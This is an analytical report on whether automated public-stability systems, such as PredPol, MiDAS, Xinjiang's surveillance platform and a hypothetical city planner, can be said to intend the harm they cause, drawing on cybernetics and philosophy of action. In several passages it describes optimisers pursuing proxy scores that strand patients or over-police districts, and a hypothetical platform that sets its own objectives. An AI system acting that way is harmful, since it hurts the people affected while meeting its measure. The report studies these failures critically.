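# Can an automated system that optimises for public stability intend the harm it does?

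## The dispute and the terms it turns on

Public bodies use software to help decide which streets to patrol, which benefit claims to hold for a second check and when to close a station. Many of these systems are optimisers, which select actions because they score well on some measure. Sometimes the actions hurt people, who then disagree with others about whether anyone, or anything, intended the harm. Philosophers of action, control engineers and criminal lawyers each have their own vocabulary for such disputes, and the partial overlap between these vocabularies causes confusion.

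The dispute is mainly between operators, who say that the system has no intent and only optimises, and critics, who say that one should look at what it does, because that is its purpose.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a preprint on catastrophic risk, presents a careful version of the operators' claim. It argues that an optimisation process can favour damaging actions simply because its decision criterion leaves out the damage, so the explanation needs neither hatred nor conscious intention. On this view, psychological language hides the mechanism. But the preprint limits the argument to systems that can usefully be modelled as pursuing an objective, and it notes that misuse, unreliable execution and organisational failure cause harm in other ways. An operator who says "it only optimises" therefore still has to show that optimisation caused the harm.

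The critics' slogan comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, who saw no point in saying that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. In a popular version, *The Purpose of a System is What It Does*, the technology writer Dash (2024) recommends starting from the assumption that "the machine is never broken" and that its results are what its designers built it to produce. This is hard to fault as a starting assumption, since it stops an institution from using its mission statement to excuse its results, but treating it as a finding would turn effects that nobody aimed at into purposes. Beer lived forty miles from a mainline railway station, at the end of a line served by a small, noisy diesel train, and he concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He granted that such examples might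 be absurd, but he took them to show that an observer imputes purpose to a system, which leaves open whether anybody aimed at the result.

Both claims can be true of the same system, then. One denies a state of mind and the other describes a pattern of results.

### What "public-stability system" covers

The systems at issue have no settled name, so this report uses "public-stability system" as a working label for an automated system that selects or ranks interventions to improve a measure of public order, safety or administrative integrity. Some real systems fit this description or come close. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a machine-learning system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that produces risk scores for child welfare screening, and systems in Los Angeles and New York that adjust traffic signals as conditions change.

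The term "predictive optimisation" is narrower than the working label, which also covers systems that make no prediction about any individual, such as one that closes a tram line when a crowd forms. Tafani (2024), in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, applies the term to machine learning that predicts what individuals will do to inform decisions about them, for instance in policing, pre-trial risk assessment and social services. She holds that such systems do not work and that the rule of law requires a ban. Her questions about what these systems do, to whom, and for whom are useful even if one doubts so sweeping a verdict.

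The label also doesn't depend on whether the software counts as artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the EU's AI Act, exclude software that only executes rules written by people. Such software can stop a payment as effectively as a trained model can. Australia's Robodebt scheme used rules of this kind to raise welfare debts automatically.

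### Objective function, proxy and feedback

A household thermostat can illustrate the technical terms. If someone sets it to 20 degrees and the sensor reads 17, the heating comes on and stays on until the room reaches 20. The thermostat works to shrink the gap |T* − T| between the setting T* and the reading T. That gap is its objective function, the quantity its makers built or trained it to raise or lower.

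A cheap thermostat contains a switch but no objective function, though an outsider could use one to describe what the switch achieves. In many optimisers, by contrast, a programmer has written the function down. The European Commission similarly distinguishes between an AI system's explicit objectives, which developers encode directly, for example as a cost function or a cumulative reward, and its implicit objectives, which an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions.

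The thermostat works by negative feedback. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes this as a loop in which a mechanism receives information about the result of its action, calculates a correction from the distance between that result and a goal, and acts to reduce the distance. Positive feedback adds to the input instead of correcting it. Santoro's article gives the example of a hypothetical city that hands traffic, energy, policing and budgets to a single optimising platform. The platform sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra police then record more incidents, and the new records support the next deployment. Santoro writes that the platform "is not malfunctioning; it is functioning as designed."

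A proxy measure is something countable that stands in for the goal people care about. The household wants to be comfortable, but the thermostat measures only the temperature at one point on the hallway wall. If a lamp is placed under the sensor, the heating cuts out and the bedrooms go cold, while the gap between the measured and set temperatures stays at zero. The gap also leaves out the fuel bill, so the heating will run through a month that the household cannot afford. Nothing has broken in either case, and it would be odd to accuse the thermostat of malice. The household might still have a fair complaint against whoever chose the device and hung it above the lamp.

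### Five things people call purpose

The purpose someone designed a thing for is a fact about its makers or buyers. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a founding paper of cybernetics, gives the example of a clock. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's own performance is merely orderly, because its movement is not directed towards a final condition. EU law makes the same distinction. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system's objectives are internal to it, while its "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends. An office chatbot might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, and the intended purpose of helping a department do its work. If somebody loaded the wrong documents, the chatbot could achieve its objective and still be useless for its intended purpose.

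Whether a thing's behaviour is goal-directed depends on how the thing operates. Behaviour is goal-directed to the degree that it is explained by the thing's tendency to reach some outcome and to adjust when conditions change. Rosenblueth and his co-authors contrast a gun, which people may use for a definite purpose or fire at random, with a torpedo that seeks its target and turns if the target moves.

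A generous observer can see almost anything as goal-directed. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, fits the description "has the goal of setting the temperature to 20", and a rock fits "has the goal of rolling downhill". Separating meaningful goals from silly ones requires a further principle. One candidate, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to judge how useful it is to explain the system in terms of goals. An observer also has to decide where the system ends, and people can draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways.

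Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts it below the minimum for agency because it only compares the temperature with a setpoint. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) agrees, because a thermostat merely reacts and cannot evaluate alternatives. Abel and his co-authors hold that the answer depends on the frame of reference. Inspecting the system's internals may not settle the matter either, since *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a system can progress towards an outcome without containing any representation of it. These disagreements are about the word "agent" and about measurement, not about how a thermostat works. An assessor can often establish that a system steers towards a low score without first settling whether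 it is an agent.

The intention with which someone acts is the end that the action serves from the agent's own point of view. For example, a person may type with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intention*, 2009). Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) opened the modern debate by distinguishing this kind of intention from intention for the future and from intentional action. On Donald Davidson's influential early account, it consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind, which requires more than steering towards an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on action gives a rough scale that runs from a fire, through a cat stalking a bird, to a person protesting against an injustice. Where software belongs on that scale depends on the standard one adopts.

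Anscombe also gives an example of a person making a defence like "it only optimises". A man pumps poisoned water into a house. He knows about the poison but says that he did not care about that and was only doing his job of pumping. Anscombe defines intentional action by a certain kind of answer to the question "Why?", and she does not count this reply as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same man as poisoning the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. So even a human being with an ordinary mind can be said to do harm intentionally without intending it. Nobody disputes that the man knew the water was poisoned, but one cannot assume that an optimiser knows about the harm it does.

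A person can intend to write a book review before opening the book. Commitment makes such a plan more than a wish, and computer scientists have tried to formalise it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a doctoral thesis, explains that Cohen and Levesque define intention through persistent goals, which an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved them or that it cannot. The thesis also notes that a standard textbook calls the search for a formal definition of intention "the road to hell". A system that picks the best-scoring option anew every hour may be strongly goal-directed yet have no plan. One that schedules a week of closures and keeps to the schedule when interrupted has at least something like a plan.

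In philosophy, intentionality is the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to represent them. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention, because beliefs, hopes and hatreds have it just as intentions do. Words and pictures have it too, through the people who use them. A crime map is about crime in this sense, but we can't infer from that what anyone meant to do with the map.

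Some policy authors use "intentionality" differently from philosophers. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, define it as a profile of behaviour made up of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. In their usage, a system with high intentionality pursues goals persistently and on its own initiative. They have good reason to want a term for that, but a reader who takes it in the philosophical sense will misunderstand their proposal.

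None of these five things is the same as consciousness. The torpedo adjusts its course, presumably without experiencing anything, and a person in dreamless sleep still plans to visit the zoo on Thursday. Chiappetta and Mahari expressly set consciousness aside in their definition, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise separates goal-directed behaviour from human-like conscious intention. Saying that a system "isn't conscious" therefore does not show that it has no goal, nor does evidence of a goal show that it feels anything. The claim that intention in the full sense requires consciousness would need a separate argument.

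### A city to test the terms on

A hypothetical city buys a system to keep its streets calm. The system computes a disorder score from things the city can count, such as recorded incidents, and chooses the action it estimates will lower the score. It can do nothing, send stewards, or suspend transit. A later version can also hold benefit payments.

When transit stops, some patients miss treatment because they cannot reach the hospital. When payments stop, some households fall into hardship. No official ordered either harm, and nothing in the code refers to patients or rent.

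The city's press officer says that the system has no intent. A patients' group says that if a machine keeps stranding sick people, stranding them is its purpose. In the terms above, the designed purpose was calm streets, the objective function is the disorder score, and the score is a proxy for calm. The press officer denies, perhaps correctly, that the system acted with an intention, but does not address its goal-directed behaviour or what the officials who kept it running had in mind. The patients' group describes a result but has not shown that the missed appointments helped lower the score.

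An assessor judging between them faces the following questions. Their order matters because a later answer is usually worthless without the earlier ones.

1. What does the system actually optimise? The aim in the city's brochure, the score in the code and the quantity that the system's choices really push down may differ.
2. What will count as intent? It is best to fix the standard before looking closely at the harm, since sympathy for either side can bend it afterwards.
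3. Does this particular harm meet the standard? Missed treatment and withheld payments may get different answers, and much depends on whether one asks for direct intent (aiming at a result) or accepts oblique intent (knowing that it is virtually certain to follow).
4. What evidence can the running system provide, and what would count against the favoured answer?
5. Whose purpose was it: the software's, its makers' or the institution's?
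6. Who deserves blame? Possibly no person meets the usual conditions, the situation that philosophers call a responsibility gap.
7. What does the law require for liability, and does it require intent at all?

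## Finding out what the system actually optimises

In October 2013 Michigan began reviewing unemployment insurance claims with an automated system called MiDAS. The state wanted more accurate and efficient service at lower cost, and the system replaced a 30-year-old mainframe and 400 employees. *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* (Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, 2022) reports that MiDAS labelled twice as many applications fraudulent as the manual process had. The state took back a record 56.9 million dollars in 2015, yet an estimated 85% of the fraud findings were false.

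The announced aims and the results don't establish what MiDAS was optimising. An assessor does better to write down five things separately: the goal the operator announced, the objective coded or trained into the system, the data that feed it, the actions it can take, and what happens to its score after it acts. The table lists these for MiDAS and the invented city.

| | MiDAS | The invented city |
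|---|---|---|
| Announced goal | Accuracy, efficiency, better service, lower costs | Calm streets |
| Coded or trained objective | Unknown | Lower the disorder score |
| Data | Unemployment claims and discrepancies in them | Recorded incidents |
| Actions | Deny a claim, or make a finding of fraud that leads to penalties and repayment | Do nothing, send stewards, suspend transit, later hold payments |
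| Score afterwards | More fraud findings and more money recovered, with most findings false | Fewer recorded incidents, whether or not the streets are calmer |

The objective of MiDAS is unknown because trade secrecy and intellectual property law covered the vendors' work. Plaintiffs later alleged that someone had rigged the system to look for fraud and find it without enough evidence. That may be true, but the false findings don't prove it, because a badly configured system with a legitimate objective could make the same errors. Whatever the objective was, if managers judged MiDAS by fraud found or money recovered, every false finding counted as a success until someone overturned it. Fewer people sought redress than expected because the appeals procedure was so confusing.

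An assessor can fill in every row for the city, but the rows differ. Suppose that 40 incidents happen on an ordinary evening and staff record 20 of them. Stewards would reduce the incidents to 30, but they would see more of them and record 27. Suspending transit would only reduce the incidents to 35, but the city would record just 10 because the station staff would have been sent home. A system that minimises recorded incidents will therefore suspend transit, although stewards would prevent more incidents. The goal is fewer incidents, but the objective function contains only the proxy, which is recorded incidents.

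### Four mechanisms

How much an objective function can explain depends on how the system works. Public-stability systems can be fixed rules, risk scores, closed-loop allocators or planners, and many combine several of these.

A fixed rule attaches a consequence to a condition, as Robodebt did when it raised debts automatically. It doesn't represent the future, it was never trained, and it doesn't optimise anything when it runs, so an operator who defends it by saying that "it only optimises" has misdescribed it. Any objective belongs to the person who chose the condition and the threshold, perhaps to save money, and the evidence for it would be in that person's files.

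A risk score estimates how likely some event is for a person or a place, given past records. Developers optimise it in training, by adjusting the model until it makes fewer errors on old cases, and in operation it simply applies what it has. Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) opens with the Chicago police "heat list", which named about 400 people as likely to be involved in violent crime. In late 2013 a police commander visited one of them, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, to warn him against committing further crimes. A forecast of this kind represents the chance of violence as things stand and carries no estimate of what the commander's visit will do to that chance. (The EU now bans some predictive policing.)

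A closed-loop allocator distributes something scarce, such as patrols, and uses the resulting data to adjust the next allocation. Some allocators optimise an explicit reward while they operate. Others refit a forecast every day and send patrols wherever the forecast is highest. This second kind represents what the police will record tomorrow, but not what difference a patrol would make.

A planner, such as the invented city's system, predicts what each available action would lead to and picks the one with the best predicted score. It optimises at the moment of choice. It represents several possible futures, but only in the variables its model contains. If no variable stands for missed hospital appointments, the forecast for a transit closure will leave them out.

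A system's name is a poor guide to how it works. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that administrators in the Chinese region of Xinjiang often graded people on a 100-point scale, with deductions for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old or just being Uyghur. This looks more like a set of rules that somebody wrote by hand than a risk score. How a system works can also change after deployment. In Santoro's hypothetical city, officials authorise an update that lets the platform set its own intermediate objectives. An assessor should therefore date each entry and check it again after every update.

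### Patrols make records, and records direct patrols

Predictive policing is the best-studied case of a closed loop. PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and other American cities used, borrowed its model from the study of earthquakes. It assigns each area r an expected rate of incidents at time t:

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over past incidents in that area, at times t_i. Each incident raises the expected rate for a while, as an earthquake brings aftershocks. θ sets the size of the rise and ω sets how fast it fades. The announced goal was to prevent crime, but the trained objective was to fit these parameters to the recorded incidents. The formula has no term for crime that nobody recorded, or for where the police were when they recorded the rest.

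Lum and Isaac tested what such a model would do with real police data. To estimate drug use without relying on the police, they built a synthetic population of Oakland, California, and combined it with a national health survey from 2011. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but in the 2010 police data, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. (Lum later explained, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that the data were actually a version of the department's crime reports.) Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups.

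That result came from skew already in the records, not from feedback. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm then assigned an increasingly high probability to most crime happening in the places it had already targeted. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows what happens if patrols inflate the records but doesn't measure how much they do so in Oakland.

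PredPol reasonably replied to Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study did not use actual PredPol predictions. PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles data and said that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. That comparison is relevant to whether a city should replace its analysts with software, but it doesn't rule out feedback, because the analysts may have used the same skewed records.

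*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent the records so far, and the mix of colours sets the odds of where the officer goes next.

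Suppose that the urn holds n_A balls for A and n_B for B, and that a visit uncovers a crime with probability λ_A or λ_B. The chance that the next ball added belongs to A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

when it ought to be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The formula multiplies each area's crime rate by the attention that the area already gets. If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, and the model never learns that the areas are alike. If the rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get about 52% of the visits, but in the long run it gets all of them.

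However, reaching the long-run result may take a very long time. If an urn has 90 balls for A and 10 for B, the next ball added is A's about 89% of the time, so the mix hardly changes. Ensign and colleagues also applied the urn to Oakland and ran the simulation 1,000 times, with a 1% chance per round that any given ball would disappear, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Based on estimated drug-use rates, the district with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with a random district. In both cases, the simulation converged on sending it 100% of patrols.

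Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reported and discovered incidents count equally, putting the Oakland rates into the urn formula gives the top district about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%, and about 66% instead of 61.0%. These errors are far smaller, but the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against that. They also simulated PredPol itself, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of records, and found that it seemed to remain susceptible to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

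The feedback loop depends heavily on who creates the records. A burglary usually enters them because the victim calls, while drug possession often enters them because an officer was there to find it. To correct for the loop, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered incidents in proportion to the attention an area gets. For example, if police visit A 90% of the time, the operator would drop 90% of what they find in A and 10% of what they find in B. With this change, the urn model converged on the right split, and the same correction could be applied to PredPol without altering its internal workings. They warn that the correction might fail if recorded crime doesn't track true crime.

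Positive feedback between patrols and crime records leads PredPol to concentrate police on one district. Its formula does not reward that concentration, and the model has no target share of patrols that it returns to after a disturbance. Its objective is therefore neither "over-police West Oakland" nor "reduce crime". The invented city's planner uses the same proxy but errs in the opposite direction. PredPol sends police where they will record more crime, whereas the planner favours actions that leave fewer people to record it.

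### A system built for social stability

Predictive policing in China targets individuals as well as places. Kang describes systems that mine messages, payments, flights, and water and power use to pick out suspicious people before they do anything. The best documented is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims since late 2016.

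Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) analyses the mobile app officials used to communicate with the platform. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. They had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so their findings are strong evidence of what the app instructed officials to do but much weaker evidence of how the central system chose its targets.

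Officials used the app to enter people's height, blood type, car colour, religious and political status and much else. The platform also drew on phone locations, checkpoints, electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Human Rights Watch (2018) had earlier seen a form that a businessman had to fill out for the platform in 2017, with questions about how often he prayed, which mosque he attended and whether he was a Uyghur.

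Much of what the platform flagged was lawful and ordinary. It sent alerts about people who used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "too long", drove a car registered to someone else or had a phone that had gone "off-grid". The app prompted officials to check for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, and to sort people into 36 problematic types. Most of the flagged behaviour had no explicit link to ethnicity or religion. Kang says administrators deducted points from people for being Uyghur, but that finding concerns how administrators graded people, not what the app prompted officials to check.

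An alert became an "investigative mission" for an official. If the alert concerned electricity use, the official visited the person, chose a reason from a menu, such as renovation, new appliances or "no explanation", then reported whether the police should look further. For people the system flagged at checkpoints, the code contained three possible instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

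According to a leaked Communist Party bulletin, published in English translation as Inkyfada's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2019), the platform notified officials of 24,412 suspicious people in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the authorities' name for the camps, and criminally detained 706. They placed another 2,096 under preventative surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could not detain for the time being.

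The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity" and does not target any ethnicity. The evidence fits that stated goal poorly. Human Rights Watch found the word "terrorism" in only one of the app's feedback forms and concluded that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. Human Rights Watch (2020) later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to camps. The South China Morning Post reported that the list gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10% of them, and that other reasons included being "born after the 1980s". The Intercept (2021) found in a separate leaked police database that authorities tracked how successfully their policies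 had reduced mosque attendance.

Human Rights Watch found no objective function in the software that optimised for detentions. Much of the platform appeared to consist of simple if-then rules, and it remained unclear how far the central system analysed data in more complex ways. The institution using the software showed clearer signs of maximising detentions. Former officers and administrators told Kang that officials issued arrest quotas. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and official documents stated that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". On this evidence, I would record the software's objective as unknown and attribute the detention targets to the institution.

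Fixed rules can also form a feedback loop, even though they don't learn. One of the platform's "problematic" categories was relatives of someone newly held for endangering security, so one detention could put a whole family under suspicion. The bulletin similarly described people whom officials had trouble checking as "risks within risks" and instructed officials to pursue them harder, so the lack of information that might have cleared someone became a reason to suspect them.

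The results could not easily expose a mistake either. If police detain a person for something that person might do, nobody learns whether the person would have done it. Kang reports that engineers once rushed to fix a bug that had made the software class hundreds of people as high-risk, so that the authorities could release them. Yet officers were told that "computers cannot lie", according to a former engineer for the Xinjiang government.

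Kang's newest evidence, from 2025, concerns the Yang family, farmers in Jiangsu province in eastern China who have sought to petition the central government over the seizure of their land. They tried to go to Beijing about 20 times in a few years, and masked men seized them, often before they had left. Maintenance contracts from that year show that the police systems targeting them were still running. According to the charges Yang Guoliang received in April 2025, police had spent about 37,000 dollars on stopping the family's "abnormal petitioning". In this case, at least, the authorities said that they were trying to reduce complaints.

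### What to request

An assessor with the power to demand records should ask for the following.

- The contract and specification, which give the announced goal and any targets that the buyer set for the vendor.
- The code or configuration that contains the objective function, with its weights, its thresholds and the date of every change. For a trained model, this includes the quantity that training reduced. For a fixed rule, it includes the memo in which somebody justified the threshold.
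- An inventory of the data, showing who creates each record and whether the system's own actions affect how many records they create.
- The complete list of available actions, including those that nobody has used, and the conditions under which the system can act without a person's approval.
- Logs of individual decisions: the data at the time, the score, the action, and what staff did next. A planner's logs should also contain the predicted score of every option it rejected, including doing nothing.
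- Retraining records, and some measure of the goal that does not depend on the system, such as a survey of victims.
- Staff quotas and performance targets, since in Xinjiang these revealed more than the code did.

Santoro wants governments to settle many of these matters before deployment. He proposes limits on what a system may optimise, documented sources for its data, thresholds that trigger human review and conditions for shutting it down. A city that followed his advice would already have much of the documentation needed to find out what its system optimises.

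The most common error is to take the objective from the press release, which may be accurate about something else. PredPol's founders called their system race-neutral and explained that it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. That describes the model's input data, but not how those data came about, what the model learned to fit or where the patrols would go. Critics who follow Beer's slogan make the opposite error if they record the harm as the objective. If the operator won't release the code, the assessor should leave the objective blank until tests of the running system provide evidence of what it is.

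## Choosing what will count as intent

The city's press officer and the patients' group could agree about every line of the planner's code and still disagree about whether the planner intended to strand anyone. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several standards for purpose or intention, and the same system can meet one and fail another. The table shows roughly how the main standards apply to the four mechanisms.

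| Standard | Fixed rule | Risk score | Closed-loop allocator | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback: it corrects its own errors | No | Only during training | Only if it steers towards a target | Yes, if it checks its results |
| Prediction: treating it as having beliefs and desires helps to predict it | No | No | A little | Yes |
| Reasons and plans: it knows what it is doing and why, or commits itself to a plan | No | No | No | In part |
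| Borrowed aims: only minds have aims of their own | Makers' or users' aims | Makers' or users' aims | Makers' or users' aims | Makers' or users' aims |
| Functional agency: it represents the world, has goals and acts on both | No | No | Minimal, if it learns from reward | Yes |

### Feedback

Scientists long distrusted the idea of purpose because a goal lies in the future, and a state that doesn't exist yet can hardly cause anything now. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes how mystical purpose seemed within a mechanistic worldview. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, a paper from 1990, adds that behaviourist psychologists treated "purpose" and "intention" as dirty words. Rosenblueth and colleagues avoided the problem in 1943. Their target-seeking torpedo needs only ordinary causes, because it responds at each moment to the present gap between its course and the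 target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin their case for applying the word "purpose" to machines with people. Someone who lifts a glass of water to their mouth chooses the goal, and the muscles move without further choices, so they argue that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not just an observer's interpretation. They then compare organisms and machines only by their inputs and outputs, and find the same broad classes of behaviour in both. An amoeba merely follows whatever it reacts to, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and engineers have built machines that behave in each of these ways. Because the method ignores internal structure, it applies whether or not the thing being studied has a mind.

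On this standard, a fixed rule has no purpose of its own, like a gun that someone else has to aim. A risk score corrects its errors only during training, so it has no purpose once in use. PredPol corrects its forecast against the records every day, so it has the purpose of matching them. It doesn't have the purpose of crowding police into one district, because that comes from positive feedback between patrols and records, which doesn't correct errors. The city's planner has a purpose if it checks the disorder score after acting and adjusts.

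Even under this permissive standard, a purposeful system can cause things that are not its purpose. Feedback that overcorrects can make a machine swing more and more widely around its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. The city's planner might similarly close a station, reopen it to a waiting crowd when the score falls, and close it again. Any injuries in the surge would result from bad control rather than from the planner's purpose.

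In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected to the 1943 paper's definitions. They count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a motionless object would be "behaving" whenever other things moved around it. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a machine's movements without tacitly bringing in human purposes. If any state a process ends in can count as its goal, then every process that ends has a goal.

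In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to a critic that people have to be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, whatever the actor is made of. They gave the example of a car that pursues a man, where the pursuit is the same whether a human or a mechanism is steering.

This is a good answer to the view that machines can't have purposes because they lack minds, but it is less useful for showing which goal a machine has. Israel Scheffler made this objection in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). A cat may crouch at a mousehole with no mouse in it, in which case no signal from a mouse can be guiding the cat. The same crouch could also serve several goals. A defender can reply that something inside the cat represents the mouse, as the setting on a thermostat represents the desired temperature. That reply seems right, and it makes the planner easier to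 assess than the cat, because the planner's objective function is written down. But it gives up the original method of looking only at inputs and outputs.

*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025), a philosophy paper from Kraków, tries to save the feedback standard by tightening it. The system has to:

- maintain its own organisation through disturbances;
- correct its errors by feedback;
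- have variables whose stability counts as its success;
- vary its response sensibly as circumstances differ;
- change its own parameters with experience;
- have enough internal variety to match the disturbances it meets.

PredPol changes its parameters but holds no variable steady. The planner can keep the disorder score low, but its vendor and the city's staff maintain its organisation, so on a strict reading it doesn't qualify either. The paper is inconsistent about thermostats. It presents them as the simplest case of regulation, with an "extremely thin" directedness, but then excludes them because they lack plasticity and variety. It calls the property "quasi-intentionality" and says that such systems behave only *as if* they were about something, but elsewhere it refers to minimal forms of genuine intentionality, so an operator and a critic could both quote it in their favour.

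### Predictive usefulness

Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do: from the physics of its circuits, from the design of its program, or by asking what a player who wanted to win and understood the position would do. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance. He holds that if it reliably predicts a great deal of a system's behaviour, then the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no further question about whether it *really* has them.

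The stance adds nothing for a fixed rule or a risk score, since anyone who has read the rule or the formula can already predict the result. Saying that PredPol "wants to be where the next crime will be recorded" is a handy summary of its formula, but it gives no further predictions. The stance is useful for the planner because the software may compare more options than anyone could work through by hand. On the evening when stewards would prevent more incidents but a transit suspension would leave fewer on record, an observer who assumes that the planner wants fewer *recorded* incidents will correctly predict the suspension, while one who assumes that it wants fewer incidents will wrongly predict stewards.

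The usual objection is that this implies thermostats have beliefs. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and the philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), treated the remark as a sign of a serious mistake. If a thermostat believes that the house is cold, belief no longer distinguishes minds from anything else.

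Dennett accepts some of this. He puts thermostats at the bottom of a scale of systems with beliefs, and the scale has no sharp lower limit. With different inputs and outputs, the same device could regulate the water in a tank, so nothing in the device itself makes its "belief" about heat. As a system becomes more richly connected to its surroundings, fewer interpretations fit it. He does exclude a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is, because everyone could already predict that it would stay there without assuming that it wants anything.

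In *Real Patterns* (1991) he gives a test that depends less on the observer. There is a pattern in some data if a description exists that is shorter than listing the data item by item, even if the description makes mistakes. Suppose that the city logs 1,000 hourly decisions, each a choice among three actions. Listing them takes 1,000 × log₂ 3, or about 1,585 bits. Now suppose that "it does whatever it expects to reduce recorded incidents" gives the right answer for 950 of them, using the data the planner had at the time. An observer who knows this rule and has the same data only has to specify which 50 hours were exceptions, and which of the other two actions the planner took in each:

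log₂ C(1000, 50) + 50 ≈ 282 + 50 = 332 bits

The pattern is real, in Dennett's sense, as long as the rule takes fewer than about 1,250 bits to state. It would exist even if nobody had noticed it. For a thermostat, "on below 20 degrees, otherwise off" is about as short as a description can be, so mentioning beliefs wouldn't shorten it.

This is a reasonable reply to the thermostat objection, but it leaves a problem that matters more to an assessor. The planner's decisions fit equally well with "it wants low records" and "it wants calm streets and wrongly believes that the records measure calm". Dennett accepts that two such interpretations may both work and that no deeper fact need decide between them. The critic would choose the first description and the press officer the second, and an assessor couldn't tell who was right from the success of their predictions.

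### Reasons and plans

Anscombe picks out intentional actions by asking "Why?" in the sense that requests the agent's reason. The question doesn't apply if the agent can truthfully answer "I was not aware I was doing that", or had to find out by observation that he was doing it. The man at the pump doesn't learn that he is pumping by watching his arm. Taylor similarly remarked, in his dispute with the cyberneticians, that agents need not observe their own behaviour to infer its purpose. The man's reasons also form an order, since he moves his arm to work the pump and works the pump to fill the tank.

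Another of Anscombe's examples helps with software. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when the list has "butter" on it, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record. A risk score is like the detective's record, because the score needs correcting when it doesn't match events. A planner's forecast also ought to match the world, but its schedule of closures is more like the shopping list, because if a tram runs on a line scheduled to be closed, somebody has failed to carry out the schedule.

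The planner could meet part of Anscombe's standard. Its log might show an order of means, in which it closes the station to keep people away and keeps people away to lower the score. It also doesn't need a camera to identify the command it has issued. But if it has no variable for patients, something close to the excuse "I was not aware" applies to its action under the description "stranding patients".

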